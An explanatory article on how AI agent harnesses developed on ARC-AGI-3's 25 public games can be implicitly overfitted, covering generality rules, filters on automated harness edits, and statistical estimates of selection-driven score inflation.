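# Detecting hidden overfitting when AI agent harnesses are developed on public test games

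## How does building a harness on public games tune it to them?

A language model takes in text, and often images, and produces text. It cannot press a key or save notes to a file on its own. To make it play a game or repair software, engineers write ordinary code that sends it observations, carries out the actions specified in its output, and then calls it again. This code, with its prompts, tools and memory files, is called an agent harness, or sometimes a scaffold or agent framework.

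Developers mostly improve harnesses by trial and error. They run the agent on a set of test tasks, look at where it failed, change something and run it again. If the tasks are public, they can repeat this as often as their budget allows, and the harness may come to fit those tasks better than new tasks of the same kind. This is a form of overfitting, which means fitting a method to chance features of the data used to develop it. Overfitting is easy to see when the code contains the solution to a test task, but hard to see when every line would make sense for any task and developers only used the test scores to choose which lines to keep.

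ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark (a standard test for comparing AI systems) made of small puzzle games. It is a good place to study the problem because anyone can play 25 of its games, while its organisers keep another 110 hidden.

### The parts of a harness

*Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines a harness as the external execution system around a model, which determines what the model sees, which tools it may call, where the agent keeps its state, how it recovers from failure and when it stops. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) lists specific components. An agent loop has the model repeatedly reason, act and observe. A tool registry lists what the model can do, such as reading a file or running a command. A context manager selects what goes into the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once, and condenses the rest. Memory carries information from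 one step or session to the next. A verifier checks whether the task succeeded instead of relying on the model's report, and other code retries failed steps, logs events and enforces safety limits.

For a puzzle game, these parts involve very specific decisions. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) points out that an ARC-AGI-3 harness can show the model the board as a picture, a grid of symbols, a list of objects or a list of what the last move changed. It can request one move at a time or a whole sequence. The benchmark prescribes none of this, so the developer has to choose.

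Harness choices can greatly affect scores, as OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the benchmark's official harness. OpenAI's researchers examined some of the attempts and found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. The researchers changed the harness to keep the reasoning and to use compaction, which summarises a long conversation and continues from the summary, instead of dropping messages. The same model then scored 38.3%.

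Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, report an even wider spread, also on the 25 public games. In the Schema harness, the model writes its theory of a game as a program, checks the program against past moves and plans with it. Four model configurations scored between 1.2% and 20.2% in the basic harness and between 86.1% and 99.2% in Schema.

### The games and the score

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds tests of general reasoning, released the benchmark in March 2026. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the format. Each turn, the player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours and picks an action. Depending on the game, that can be one of five keys, an undo or a click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do, what the shapes mean or what counts as winning. Every game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine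 what the player learned in earlier ones.

*PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two of the public games. In tu93, the player crosses a maze and disarms turrets on the way to a goal tile. In g50t, "rewinding" creates a ghost that repeats the player's previous path, and the player has to plan each run so that ghosts hold switches open. The designers required every game to be new compared with both existing video games and the rest of the collection, so a trick that helps in one game may not help in another.

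Developers can play the 25 public games, read their code and run agents on them without limit. The ARC Prize Foundation tests commercial models on another 55 games, which are called semi-private because testing sends them to outside companies' servers. The foundation's *Official Testing Policy* acknowledges that some leakage is possible over time. The last 55 games are fully private. The foundation uses them for its prize competition and gives very few partners access. Both sets of 55 are hidden from ordinary developers, and the foundation chose them to share few mechanics with the public games.

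The score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency, or RHAE. It rewards an agent for finishing levels and for doing so in few moves. For each game the foundation had ten members of the public play it for the first time, and it took a roughly median action count for each level as the human baseline. A level's score is the square of the baseline divided by the agent's count:

level score = (human actions / agent actions)², up to a ceiling of 115%

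If the human baseline is 10 actions and the agent needs 100, the ratio is 0.1 and the level score is 1%. An agent that needs 20 actions gets 25%. An unfinished level scores zero.

Within a game, level 1 has weight 1, level 2 has weight 2 and so on, and the game's score cannot exceed the weighted share of levels that the agent completed. The benchmark score is the plain average over games. In a six-level game the weights add up to 21, so the last level accounts for 6/21 of the total weight, or about 29%. With 25 games, completing one more final level at human efficiency raises the benchmark score by about 1.1 points. A harness change that lets the agent complete one late level in one game is therefore visible in the benchmark score.

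At launch, the best commercial model scored 0.5% on the semi-private games. Later in 2026, a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% on them with a minimal harness and 99.9% with one that preserves the model's reasoning and uses compaction, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

### The development loop

A developer starts with a simple base harness, against which later gains are measured. Running it on the 25 public games produces a score and a log for each. The developer reads the logs of the worst games and forms a hypothesis about what went wrong. For example, the agent may have repeated a useless move forty times or lost a rule it had worked out two levels earlier. The developer then changes a prompt, a tool or the memory format, reruns the same games, and keeps the change if the average score rises or reverts it if the score falls. After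 a few dozen rounds, the harness consists largely of changes that were kept because they raised the average on those 25 games.

Researchers were tuning systems to their evaluation data long before today's agents. *human in loop learning* (2006), a post on a blog for natural language processing researchers, describes the field's normal routine: train a model, evaluate it on development data, add features to correct the errors, and evaluate again. The researchers wait until they are satisfied before running the model once on separate test data, and they publish that score. Developers working with a public set of games can easily skip this last step and announce the same score that guided their work.

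A well-documented example is Tycho, a harness in which the agent can write a small program that simulates the game it is playing. Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati (2026), in *Tycho*, picked five public games at random for development. They then compared four policies on all 25 public games with the same model, Claude Opus 4.8:

| Policy | RHAE on the 25 public games |
|---|---|
| The agent plays without writing a simulation | 79.07 |
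| The agent writes and repairs its own simulation | 85.36 |
| The agent may ask a separate builder to do it | 88.49 |
| The harness calls the builder whenever the simulation fails a check | 83.07 |

Of the four policies, Lehmann and colleagues kept the one that provides a separate builder on request and ran it on the same 25 games with two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5. Both scored 100. None of the policies refers to any game, and the researchers disclose the selection step. But they used all 25 games to choose the policy that then scored 100 on them.

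Harness revision can also be automated. Lehmann and Vahdati had AI models revise their own harnesses twice after seeing results from five games. Scores rose by an average of 8.42 points on those five games and 2.80 points on twenty others that had supplied no feedback.

### Explicit and implicit tuning

A harness can fit the public games in two ways. The first is explicit tuning, which is content that names, recognises or solves a particular public game. The ARC Prize Foundation deliberately built an extreme example, an open-source "harness" that replays recorded human moves and scores 100% on every public game. Anyone who reads the code can see that it would be useless on a game it has no recording for.

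Implicit tuning is the fit to public games that comes from choosing among general-looking options by their public scores. Suppose a developer suspects from the logs that the agent keeps losing track of discoveries from earlier levels. The developer drafts three memory rules: write a note at the end of every level, write one every twenty moves, or write one whenever a move changes more than fifty cells of the grid. The developer tests all three on the public games and keeps the fifty-cell rule because it does best, helping on six games, hurting on two and making no difference on the rest.

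The rule may have won because doors, rotations and switches redraw a large part of the board in those six public games, so a big visual change usually marks something worth writing down. The harness's threshold of fifty reflects that pattern, which may not hold in other games. In a hidden game where the decisive event changes one cell while the scenery scrolls at every step, the same rule would miss the event and fill the notes with records of scrolling. But the rule doesn't mention any game, so a reviewer would see it as sensible advice for any grid puzzle, and the developer, if asked, would sincerely say it wasn't specific to the benchmark.

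The fifty-cell rule may also be a real improvement, which makes implicit tuning hard to argue about. A higher public score can combine a benefit that would show up on any game, a fit to patterns in these particular games, and some luck, since agents do not play the same way twice. When Lehmann and Vahdati ran one unchanged harness ten times on the same twenty games, its scores had a standard deviation of 3.99 points. The public average does not separate these three effects, so a developer who keeps whatever scored highest is selecting for all of them.

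Real memory rules look much like the invented one. PRO-LONG appends every observation, action and outcome to a log and lets the agent search the log with code. On the public games, it scored an average of 18.0 points higher than the same coding agent without the log. TELL, an entry on the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, collects confirmed knowledge in a memory file and scored 43.9% on the same games. Neither description contains anything specific to a game. The public ARC-AGI-3 score alone cannot settle whether PRO-LONG's idea is general, but Fox and colleagues found some evidence that it is when they also tried it on NetHack, a very different kind of game, where scores reached up to 2.2 times those of the base agent.

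### Why honest developers do it too

Developers can overfit a harness to public games without cheating. *Clever Methods of Overfitting* (2005), by the machine-learning researcher John Langford, lists "human-loop overfitting" among the ways researchers end up overstating how well their systems work. A person takes part in the learning process, for example by looking at the data and picking the method, and nobody accounts for the overfitting that the person and the computer produce together. This can happen even when the algorithm has seen only the data it was allowed to see, because the person who chose it has seen the rest. As a remedy, Langford advises, "Make sure test examples are not available to the human." Public games don't meet this condition because they are deliberately made available to developers.

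Another of Langford's entries, "old datasets", describes how a whole field can overfit. After a dataset is released, people design new algorithms to do better on it, look at the results and design again, so performance on that dataset becomes better than one should expect on future data. Langford thinks that keeping the test examples private slows this down but does not stop it. Langford admits using old datasets in this way and says that some of the methods on the list are very difficult to avoid.

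Gelman and Loken (2013) argue in *The garden of forking paths* that a p-value can mislead even when a researcher runs only one test. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as strong as the observed one if there were no real effect. It misleads when a researcher runs twenty tests and reports the best, and they argue that it also misleads when a researcher runs a single test but settles the details after looking at the data. Gelman and Loken write y for the data and φ for the choices in the analysis, such as which cases to exclude or which groups to compare. A researcher who fixes these choices in advance computes T(y; φ), while one who lets the data suggest them computes T(y; φ(y)) and would have run a different test on different data.

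Gelman and Loken give the example of a study of whether Democrats and Republicans perform differently on a maths test depending on whether its questions concern health care or the military. If the effect appeared only among men, the researcher could explain that men are more ideological; if it appeared only among women, the explanation could be that women are more sensitive to context. Either result would fit the theory, and either analysis would feel like the obvious one after the researcher had seen the data. Gelman and Loken regret having called this problem "fishing", because the word suggests that a researcher tried one analysis after another. Researchers who know they didn't do that then wrongly conclude that the problem doesn't affect their work.

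The argument carries over to harnesses with little change. Let y be the scores and logs from the public games and φ the design of the harness. A developer who reads the logs, writes one memory rule and runs it once can truthfully report having tried no alternatives. But a different set of 25 games would have produced different failures, and the developer would have written a different rule. Unlike a p-value computed in this way, which is itself wrong, a score of 88 on the public games correctly describes performance on those games. The error is to treat it as a forecast for games that did not influence the design.

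Tycho's results show how the choice of public games can affect which policy developers keep. Lehmann and colleagues resampled the 25 games to measure how much each comparison depended on the particular mix. The builder-on-request policy beat playing without a simulation by 9.42 points (95% interval 3.97 to 15.76), so that result does not depend on a few games. It led the agent that writes its own simulation by 3.14 points (−2.61 to 9.28) and automatic repair by 5.43 points (−6.73 to 16.44). Both of these intervals include zero, so another policy could well have come first on a different 25 games, and the researchers would have kept that one by the same reasonable procedure.

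Rubin (2017), in *An evaluation of four solutions to the forking paths problem*, restates the mechanism in terms of replication, counting the analyses that researchers would have run on other samples as additional tests that raise the chance of a false positive. So a full list of what somebody tried is not enough to assess that chance. Gelman (2016), in *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values*, makes the same point about published studies, saying that one would also have to know which analyses the researchers would have done if the data had been different. For a harness, the list would also need the rules that developers would have written if they had worked with other games.

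How much this matters depends on the size of the gain. Gelman and Loken acknowledge that forking paths would do little harm where real differences are large, samples are large and measurement errors are small. OpenAI's two settings come close to meeting the first condition. They raised the score by 25 points, and there was reason to expect a benefit because the company already trained and deployed its models with them. GPT-6 Astra also did far better later on the semi-private games in a harness with the same two features. If a memory rule adds three points in one run over 25 games, the gain is small, with no prior reason to expect it and no later result on semi-private games to support it.

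## What do generality rules forbid, and what do they miss?

Some benchmark organisers have written rules against fitting a harness to public tasks. These generality rules require a harness to be general-purpose, or to contain nothing specific to the benchmark's tasks. Some are content rules, which cover what is in the code, prompts and memory files. Others are origin rules, which cover who made the harness, what they had seen and why they kept this version. Anyone who has the files can check a content rule, but checking an origin rule requires knowledge of events that may have left no record.

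### The rules for ARC-AGI-3

In its ARC-AGI-3 paper, the ARC Prize Foundation describes two kinds of overfitting. Task-specific overfitting means creating an agent with knowledge of the public games and then evaluating it on those games. This includes training a model on the games or using a harness "specifically configured by someone with knowledge of the public environments". Domain-specific overfitting means building an agent to play ARC-AGI-3 games in general, for example by training it on many synthetic lookalikes or by writing ARC-AGI-3 strategies into its harness. The foundation warns that even hand-picking an agent's tools can raise the score without improving performance in any other domain.

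The definition of task-specific overfitting is mainly about how a rule or harness was developed. It covers the earlier example of the fifty-cell memory rule, however general the rule sounds, because its developer had read the logs of the public games. It also covers Tycho, whose developers compared four policies on all 25 games. Under a strict reading, it covers almost any harness with a published score on the public games, since few people would build one without looking at them.

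The foundation concedes that it cannot enforce such a rule, because it cannot ensure that designers don't use the public games in their work. For this reason, and because it considered the public games easier than the hidden ones, it decided never to report public scores on its official leaderboard. That leaderboard is for systems that nobody has specially prepared for ARC-AGI-3. The foundation originally planned to give every model the same short prompt, with no tools and no harness. It now reports results for a minimal Standard harness and for a Provider Adapter harness, which uses a provider's own features for managing long conversations.

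Outsiders cannot inspect how a company trained a commercial model, so the ARC Prize Foundation uses an indirect safeguard in its testing policy. It requires commercial APIs to earn more than $10 million a month, on the theory that companies with that many paying customers are under pressure to make their models work on much more than a benchmark. That pressure does not prevent a company from also tuning a model to ARC-AGI-3.

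Harness developers can submit their work to a separate community leaderboard, for which ARC Prize sets three conditions in the repository's README. The method must be general-purpose, so that it could plausibly work on unseen games. The whole system must be public and reproducible, since publishing only its solutions would not show how it found them. The submission must also contribute a new idea. The README excludes per-task hardcoding, answer keys derived from humans and lookup tables of solutions, even if they score highly. Each week, a maintainer gives submissions what the testing policy calls a light review.

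The same README calls self-reported scores "untrustworthy by design". In June 2026 it also said the website would not display them, but by November the ARC Prize Foundation was listing them on its leaderboard page. The foundation says there that it will not independently verify entries except in extraordinary cases and encourages the community to check the results.

The community leaderboard therefore relies mainly on a content rule. This is practical because a maintainer reviewing a submission can read the code but did not watch the developer write it.

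### What a code reader can catch

The foundation's replay harness, which scored 100% on the public games, is an easy case for a content rule. The human moves such a program would need are freely available. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* announced the release of 342 step-by-step human replays of the 25 games. Tycho also scored 100 on those games, so a reviewer could not distinguish the two systems by score but could by reading their code. The replay harness depends on stored human moves for each game, which the README forbids as an answer key.

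Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *AI Agents That Matter*, point out that a lookup table could in principle score 100% on many agent benchmarks. They consider overfitting more serious than contamination of a language model's training data, because a developer can program knowledge of the test tasks directly into an agent. Agent benchmarks also tend to be small, often with only a few hundred tasks.

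Kapoor and colleagues' main case is an agent called STeP, which led the WebArena leaderboard when they studied it. WebArena has 812 tasks on copies of six websites, including Reddit and GitLab. STeP completed 35.8% of the tasks, more than twice as many as the best baseline in the original WebArena paper. The researchers found that STeP's developers had hardcoded policies for the benchmark's specific tasks. For example, several tasks require opening a user's profile on the Reddit copy, and STeP does this by adding "/user/" and the person's name to the web address.

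A code reader can find that policy and see that it would break if the site changed its addresses. Even a small weakness like this can matter because an agent may need to call dozens of policies in a single task. If each call had a 1% chance of failing after a site update, a task with 30 calls would fail about 26% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰).

It is less clear whether the policy breaks a rule. STeP's developers wanted to build reusable policies for tasks that they knew in advance, and Kapoor and colleagues agree that the design makes sense for that purpose. The score misleads only people who take it as a measure of how well STeP would handle the web at large. They therefore argue that benchmark designers should decide how general an agent is supposed to be and hold out test material to match. They classified 33 agent benchmarks by four levels of generality:

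| Intended generality | What the benchmark should hold out | Benchmarks that do so or plan to |
|---|---|---|
| One task under fixed conditions | New examples of the same kind | 1 of 2 |
| One task under changing conditions | Examples from changed conditions | 4 of 10 |
| Any task in one domain | Whole tasks | 3 of 18 |
| Tasks in many domains | Whole domains | 0 of 3 |

Seventeen of the 33 had no holdout and no announced plan for one. WebArena could belong to either of the middle levels, depending on whether its designers wanted to measure if agents can cope with changing websites or if they can do any task on the web. The first aim would require hidden tests on altered versions of its sites, and the second would require hidden tests with unfamiliar tasks, for example on new websites, but WebArena had neither.

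Under the same scheme, ARC-AGI-3's 110 hidden games are a suitable holdout for a benchmark that covers one domain, because each game is a new task. They can expose a harness that fits only the public games. But the foundation also wants to discount harnesses made for ARC-AGI-3 as a whole, and Kapoor and colleagues' principle requires a holdout from another domain to detect those. PRO-LONG's trial on NetHack was a small test of this kind. For its official leaderboard, the foundation instead uses an origin rule and tests systems that nobody prepared for the benchmark.

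Kapoor and colleagues hold benchmark designers responsible for preventing shortcuts, arguing that it is much easier to design a benchmark without shortcuts than to check every agent for them.

### Filters on automatic edits

Some researchers who let a language model revise a harness have used content rules to filter its edits. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this for a coding agent in *HarnessCompass*, using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from Python software projects. The revising model saw results from 50 of the problems, and the researchers kept the other 450 for evaluation.

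Their filter, called a generalization gate, is a set of instructions to the revising model. The model may not write a task's identifier, a test's name, or any function, class or file path from the software under repair into the harness. It also may not add code that reacts to words found only in particular tasks, or record that a certain task needed a certain change. Before writing anything, it must answer the question "Would this still help a task from a library I have never seen?"

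In *HarnessEvolve* (Jiang, Chu and colleagues, 2026), a separate model checks each edit, so that the model proposing it does not evaluate its own work. The checker scores each edited file from 0 to 1 for how directly it embeds questions the agent failed, together with their answers. It rejects the edit if any file scores above 0.8 or if the edit adds more than five worked examples to a file. The proposing model then receives the reason for the rejection and can revise the edit up to three times.

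There is some evidence that these filters help. On a set of questions about telecommunications networks, Jiang and colleagues' system answered 86.9% correctly with the filter and 80.1% without it. With only the gate added to their basic procedure, Zhang and colleagues' agent solved 62.0% of the 50 development tasks and 58.4% of the 450 other tasks. An earlier method, AHE, solved about as many of the development tasks (63.0%) but only 54.7% of the other tasks. This comparison is weaker evidence than the first, because AHE differs from Zhang and colleagues' system in more than the gate.

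But a harness can pass the filter and still fit its development tasks. Zhang and colleagues next had the agent report what it had found difficult about using the harness, and gave these reports to the revising model as extra evidence. The gate stayed in place:

| Harness | 50 development tasks | 450 other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 54.0% | 51.6% |
| Revised with the gate | 62.0% | 58.4% |
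| Revised with the gate and the agent's reports | 66.0% | 55.8% |

The extra evidence raised the score on the development tasks by 4 points and lowered it on the other tasks by 2.6. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the new edits may have overfitted to the development tasks. Chance may explain part of the change, since 4 points is two tasks out of 50 and they report one harness for each setting. When they added a step that merged separately developed edits and removed redundant ones, the score on the other tasks rose to 60.4%.

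The gate's wording suggests that an overfitted edit could pass if it is reworded in general terms. If a draft edit names a task, test, function or file, the revising model must either rewrite it as a general criterion or drop it. For example, the instructions recommend replacing a fix for one data format with a criterion for deciding when to repair shared code and when to make a local change. This rewriting may produce a useful principle. It may also remove the task's name but leave the edit implicitly tuned to the same 50 tasks, because the model still chose that criterion over others in response to failures on them.

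*Bad Genius* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) makes the more general objection that a fixed filter can only cover the kinds of shortcut its designers anticipated.

### Chollet's line

OpenAI's use of two API settings on ARC-AGI-3 raised the question of whether a general feature can count as tuning. François Chollet, a co-founder of the foundation, responded in remarks quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He ruled out harnesses that are "custom-made to solve the benchmark" or that contain knowledge of its format, but accepted general-purpose API settings if the provider did not develop them for ARC-AGI-3 and all API users can turn them on. Letting providers use different settings could make comparisons less equal, but Chollet considered this acceptable as long as the settings and costs are clearly reported.

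This line combines rules of different kinds. A reader can check the code for knowledge of the format and the provider's documentation to see whether a setting is available to everyone. Judging whether somebody made a feature for the benchmark requires evidence of its origin. Outside evidence existed in this case because OpenAI was already using both settings in ChatGPT and in its coding agent, Codex. An origin rule can work when a feature has a public history like this, but a new memory rule in one developer's harness usually has no such history.

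Chollet's conditions also don't cover how the settings are chosen. OpenAI's researchers turned these two on after studying attempts at ARC-AGI-3 games, but the gain was so large that this is not much of a concern. Suppose, though, that a provider offers ten general settings that can each be on or off. It could run many of the 1,024 combinations on the public games and publish the best result. Every setting would satisfy Chollet's conditions, even though the provider had selected the combination for its score on those games.

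The boundary can also shift over time. The foundation expects the best ideas from harness research to become part of commercial models. This happened with chain-of-thought prompting, which outside researchers first applied to GPT-3 and which later led to OpenAI's o1 model. If a developer invents a memory method for ARC-AGI-3 and a provider later offers it to every customer, the method will meet Chollet's condition of being generally available but fail his condition of not being developed for the benchmark.

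### Two identical harnesses

The limits of reading code are easiest to see with two identical harnesses. Suppose a developer named Ana arrives at the fifty-cell memory rule as in the earlier example, by keeping the best of three on the public games. Another developer, Ben, has never seen an ARC-AGI-3 game. He knows only that the agent will play puzzles on a large grid, thinks big changes are probably worth recording, and sets the threshold at fifty cells because it is a round number. Ana and Ben add their rules to the same base harness, and the resulting files are identical.

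Ana's and Ben's files don't differ, so a reviewer who applies the same standard to both must either pass Ana's harness, which was tuned, or reject Ben's, which wasn't. A more careful reviewer or a longer list of forbidden content would not change this.

Running the harnesses would not separate them either, because with the same model they have the same expected score on every game, public or hidden. But Ana's way of working gives her less protection than Ben's against being misled by a public score. She picked the best of three results, and the best of several results is likely to have benefited from some luck. Ben's choice did not depend on the public games, so luck was as likely to lower his score as to raise it. If a hundred developers worked like Ana, their public scores would on average overstate how well their harnesses do on new games of the same kind, while the errors would roughly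 cancel out if they all worked like Ben. To judge how far to trust a public score, a reviewer therefore needs to know how the developer worked, which the file does not record.

Real files sometimes contain clues to overfitting. An unexplained threshold of 47 would look suspicious, as would a comment that mentions a public game. The foundation found a similar clue in the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on an earlier ARC benchmark, where tasks represent colours as numbers. The model correctly treated 3 as green, although the prompt hadn't named the benchmark or explained the colour code. The foundation took this as strong evidence that the model had learned from ARC data.

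A clue can show that tuning took place, but a file without clues may also have been tuned. Ana could have found that 47 worked best and rounded it to 50. The two memory rules she rejected left no trace in the final harness, even though rejecting them was part of the tuning. Asking whether the surviving rule sounds sensible doesn't help much either, because people can usually find a good reason for a pattern once they have seen it, as Gelman and Loken's example of the maths test showed.

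### Will the hidden games settle it?

One reply is that reviewers do not need to detect any of this, because a harness that fits the public games too closely will do badly on the hidden ones. The foundation's prize competition, which scores entries on hidden games, offers some support. In its announcement of the first milestone prize in 2026, ARC Prize mentions that a winning entrant had not found local checks on the public games a reliable guide to the leaderboard. Competitors who choose their entries by public score alone can therefore expect to lose to others whose entries generalise better.

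This works elsewhere only if somebody runs the harness on hidden games. The ARC Prize Foundation does not do that for community entries by default, so most of them have only a public score. Its board selects a few exceptional entries, which must be open source, finish within 12 hours and cost no more than $10,000 to run. DreamTeam, a community entry in which six agents work together, cost $18,000 on the 25 public games alone.

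Overfitting also has to be large enough to notice. The foundation accepts a new verified ARC-AGI-3 score if the public and semi-private results are within 15 points, so a harness with a public score inflated by ten points could pass. It is also unclear which score should be higher without overfitting. In April 2026 the foundation described the public games as easier than the hidden ones, but in its current policy it describes them as harder than the semi-private set. A tuned harness may still beat the base harness on hidden games, but by a smaller margin than on the public ones. Its developer would then lose only the inflated part of the gain.

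Finally, the hidden games can reveal overfitting only if they differ from the public ones in the features the harness has been fitted to. Their mechanics are different, so a rule that depends on the public games' doors and switches may fail on them. But they share the public games' grid, colours and set of possible actions. Zhu and colleagues warn that a harness can also exploit benchmark-wide shortcuts, which are regularities of the format that help on hidden tasks too but are not needed to solve them. A harness that relies on one would keep its advantage on all 110 hidden games.

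## How much can a score rise through selection alone?

When a developer tries several harnesses and keeps the one that scores highest, some of its lead is likely to be luck. How many points this adds depends on the number of games, how many harnesses the developer tried, how similar they were, and whether the developer had seen earlier scores when designing the later ones. With only 25 public games, the effect can be large.

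### A list fixed in advance

Suppose a developer lists several harnesses before running any of them, and the public games are a random sample from a large supply of similar games. A harness's true score is its average over the whole supply, and its public score is its average over the sample. Both scores lie between 0 and 1 (0 to 100 points).

For a single harness, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits how far apart the two scores are likely to be. If n is the number of games, the probability that they differ by more than some margin ε is at most 2·exp(−2ε²n). For k harnesses, the probability that at least one of them is off by more than ε cannot exceed the sum of the separate probabilities. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, a study of leaderboards for machine learning competitions, add them up to get 2k·exp(−2ε²n). Setting this equal to a small probability δ and solving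 for the margin gives

ε = √( ln(2k/δ) / (2n) )

where ln is the natural logarithm. With probability at least 1 − δ, all k public scores are within ε of the true scores. For δ = 0.05, the margins are:

| Harnesses on the list (k) | 25 games | 55 games |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 points | 18 points |
| 100 | 41 points | 27 points |
| 10,000 | 51 points | 34 points |

The margin grows slowly with the length of the list because k appears inside a logarithm. It also shrinks slowly as games are added. For a list of 100 harnesses, reducing it to 5 points would take about 1,660 games.

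These are worst-case bounds, and real errors are usually much smaller. Hoeffding's inequality holds even for a harness whose scores vary as much as possible, with 0 on half of the games and 100 on the other half. Adding up the probabilities also makes the bounds looser, because similar harnesses tend to have similar errors.

On a large benchmark, scores can stay accurate after many tests, even in the worst case. ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, has 50,000 validation images. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) used a sharper version of the same argument to calculate that researchers could test 257,397 classifiers on those images and still have a 95% chance that every score was within one percentage point of the classifier's true accuracy. With 25 games, the worst-case bound on the error is 27 points, even for a single harness.

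### A typical case

A more realistic estimate must account for how much scores vary from game to game. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists Claude Opus 4.8's score on each of the 25 public games when run in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The average was 44.3 and the standard deviation was about 35 points, with scores ranging from 0 on one game to 100 on three.

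Dividing 35 by the square root of 25 gives a standard error of about 7 points. This is the typical distance between the average on 25 randomly drawn games and the true score.

Suppose a developer tests 100 variants that are all equally good, and luck affects each one independently. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution averages about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring variant will look 17 to 18 points better than it is. If every variant has a true score of 44, the developer can expect to announce a score of about 62 without having improved anything. With only ten variants, the top scorer would look about 11 points too good. With 55 games instead of 25, the standard error is just under 5 points, and the top scorer of 100 variants would look about 12 points too good.

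### Variants that resemble one another

Variants of a harness use the same model and most of the same code, so their scores are not independent. A game that suits one variant will usually suit the others. If the public games happen to be easy, every score will be too high by about the same amount, and choosing the best variant does not increase this part of the error.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, split the error of each candidate into a shared part and an individual part. For equally good candidates, the best one's expected overstatement is the standard error of the individual part multiplied by a number that depends only on how many candidates there are. This number is about 1.03 for four candidates, 1.77 for sixteen and 2.5 for a hundred. If any two variants' game scores have a correlation of ρ, the individual part has a standard error of √(1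 − ρ) times the full 7 points. The best variant then looks too good by:

| Correlation between variants | Best of 3 | Best of 10 | Best of 30 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 points | 10.9 points | 14.4 points | 17.7 points |
| 0.46 | 4.4 points | 8.0 points | 10.6 points | 13.0 points |
| 0.9 | 1.9 points | 3.4 points | 4.6 points | 5.6 points |

The middle row comes from a real pair of harnesses. Wang and colleagues also ran Opus 4.8 in a reduced version of VISTA, a harness for visual puzzles. The model's game scores there had a correlation of 0.46 with its scores in Claude Code. The two averages were a point apart, at 43.3 and 44.3, but scores on some games differed greatly. On the game cd82, the model scored 10.5 in Claude Code and 100 in the reduced VISTA. On tr87, it scored 71.4 in Claude Code and 0.6 in the reduced VISTA.

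Two versions of one memory rule would probably be more alike than that, but chance differences between runs limit how closely their scores can agree. Lehmann and Vahdati measured a standard deviation of 3.99 points between runs on 20 games, which would be about 3.6 points on 25 games. With that much noise, a developer who ran one harness 100 times and reported the best run would overstate its score by about 9 points. Averaging four runs of each variant would halve this kind of error.

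Image classifiers also tend to get the same images right and wrong. Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. The researchers could guarantee accurate scores for about four times as many models when they took this similarity into account.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated how much luck had inflated the top score on 14 benchmarks for language models and agents. They repeatedly drew a random subset of a benchmark's tasks, ranked all the entries on it and measured how far the new winner's score on the subset exceeded its score on the full benchmark. They then scaled the average excess to the full number of tasks to get their estimate. Because each draw scores every entry on the same tasks, the method allows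 for any correlation between entries.

The two benchmarks with only 50 tasks had the largest corrections, 3.1 points for one with seven entries and 3.9 points for one with 81. On the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the correction was 0.9 points. Thirteen of its 173 entries were too close for the researchers to tell apart. If those thirteen had been equally good and independent, the best score would have been about 3 points too high. Similarity between the entries and real differences in their quality together removed more than two thirds of that effect.

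Even 0.9 points matters on a leaderboard where scores rise in small steps. The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than the estimated inflation. Xu and colleagues' method accounts only for luck in the choice of tasks, not for variation between runs or any tuning to earlier results.

The same reasoning applies to Tycho, whose developers chose the highest-scoring of four policies on the 25 public games. Their resampling intervals imply that the winner's lead has a standard error of about 3 points against two of the other policies and about 6 points against the third. If all four policies were equally good, choosing the highest-scoring one would therefore add about 2 to 4 points. The winner led the runner-up by 3.1 points.

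Usually, though, some variants really are better than others, so part of the winner's lead is real. Hu and Tang's model implies that the real share of the winner's lead over the average variant is, on average, s²/(s² + e²), where s is the standard deviation of the variants' true scores and e is the standard error of the individual part. If s is 3 points and e is 5 points, the real share is 9/34, or about 26%. The best of ten variants would then appear to lead the average by 9 points, of which about 2.4 would be real. In Hu and Tang's experiments, in which language models rewrote their own instructions, the real share was between 1% and 51% when the models chose the best candidate on 16 test items.

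Luck also affects developers who test only one change at a time and keep it if the score rises. Suppose a new rule lowers the true score by 3 points, and the measured difference has a standard error of 3 points. The rule has a 16% chance of looking like an improvement and staying in the harness. When it does, the average reported gain is about 1.6 points, although the harness has become 3 points worse.

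### When earlier scores shape the next harness

The bound in the first table holds only if the developer chose all the harnesses without looking at the public games. In ordinary development, a team breaks this condition as soon as it changes its model in response to a score, as Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) points out.

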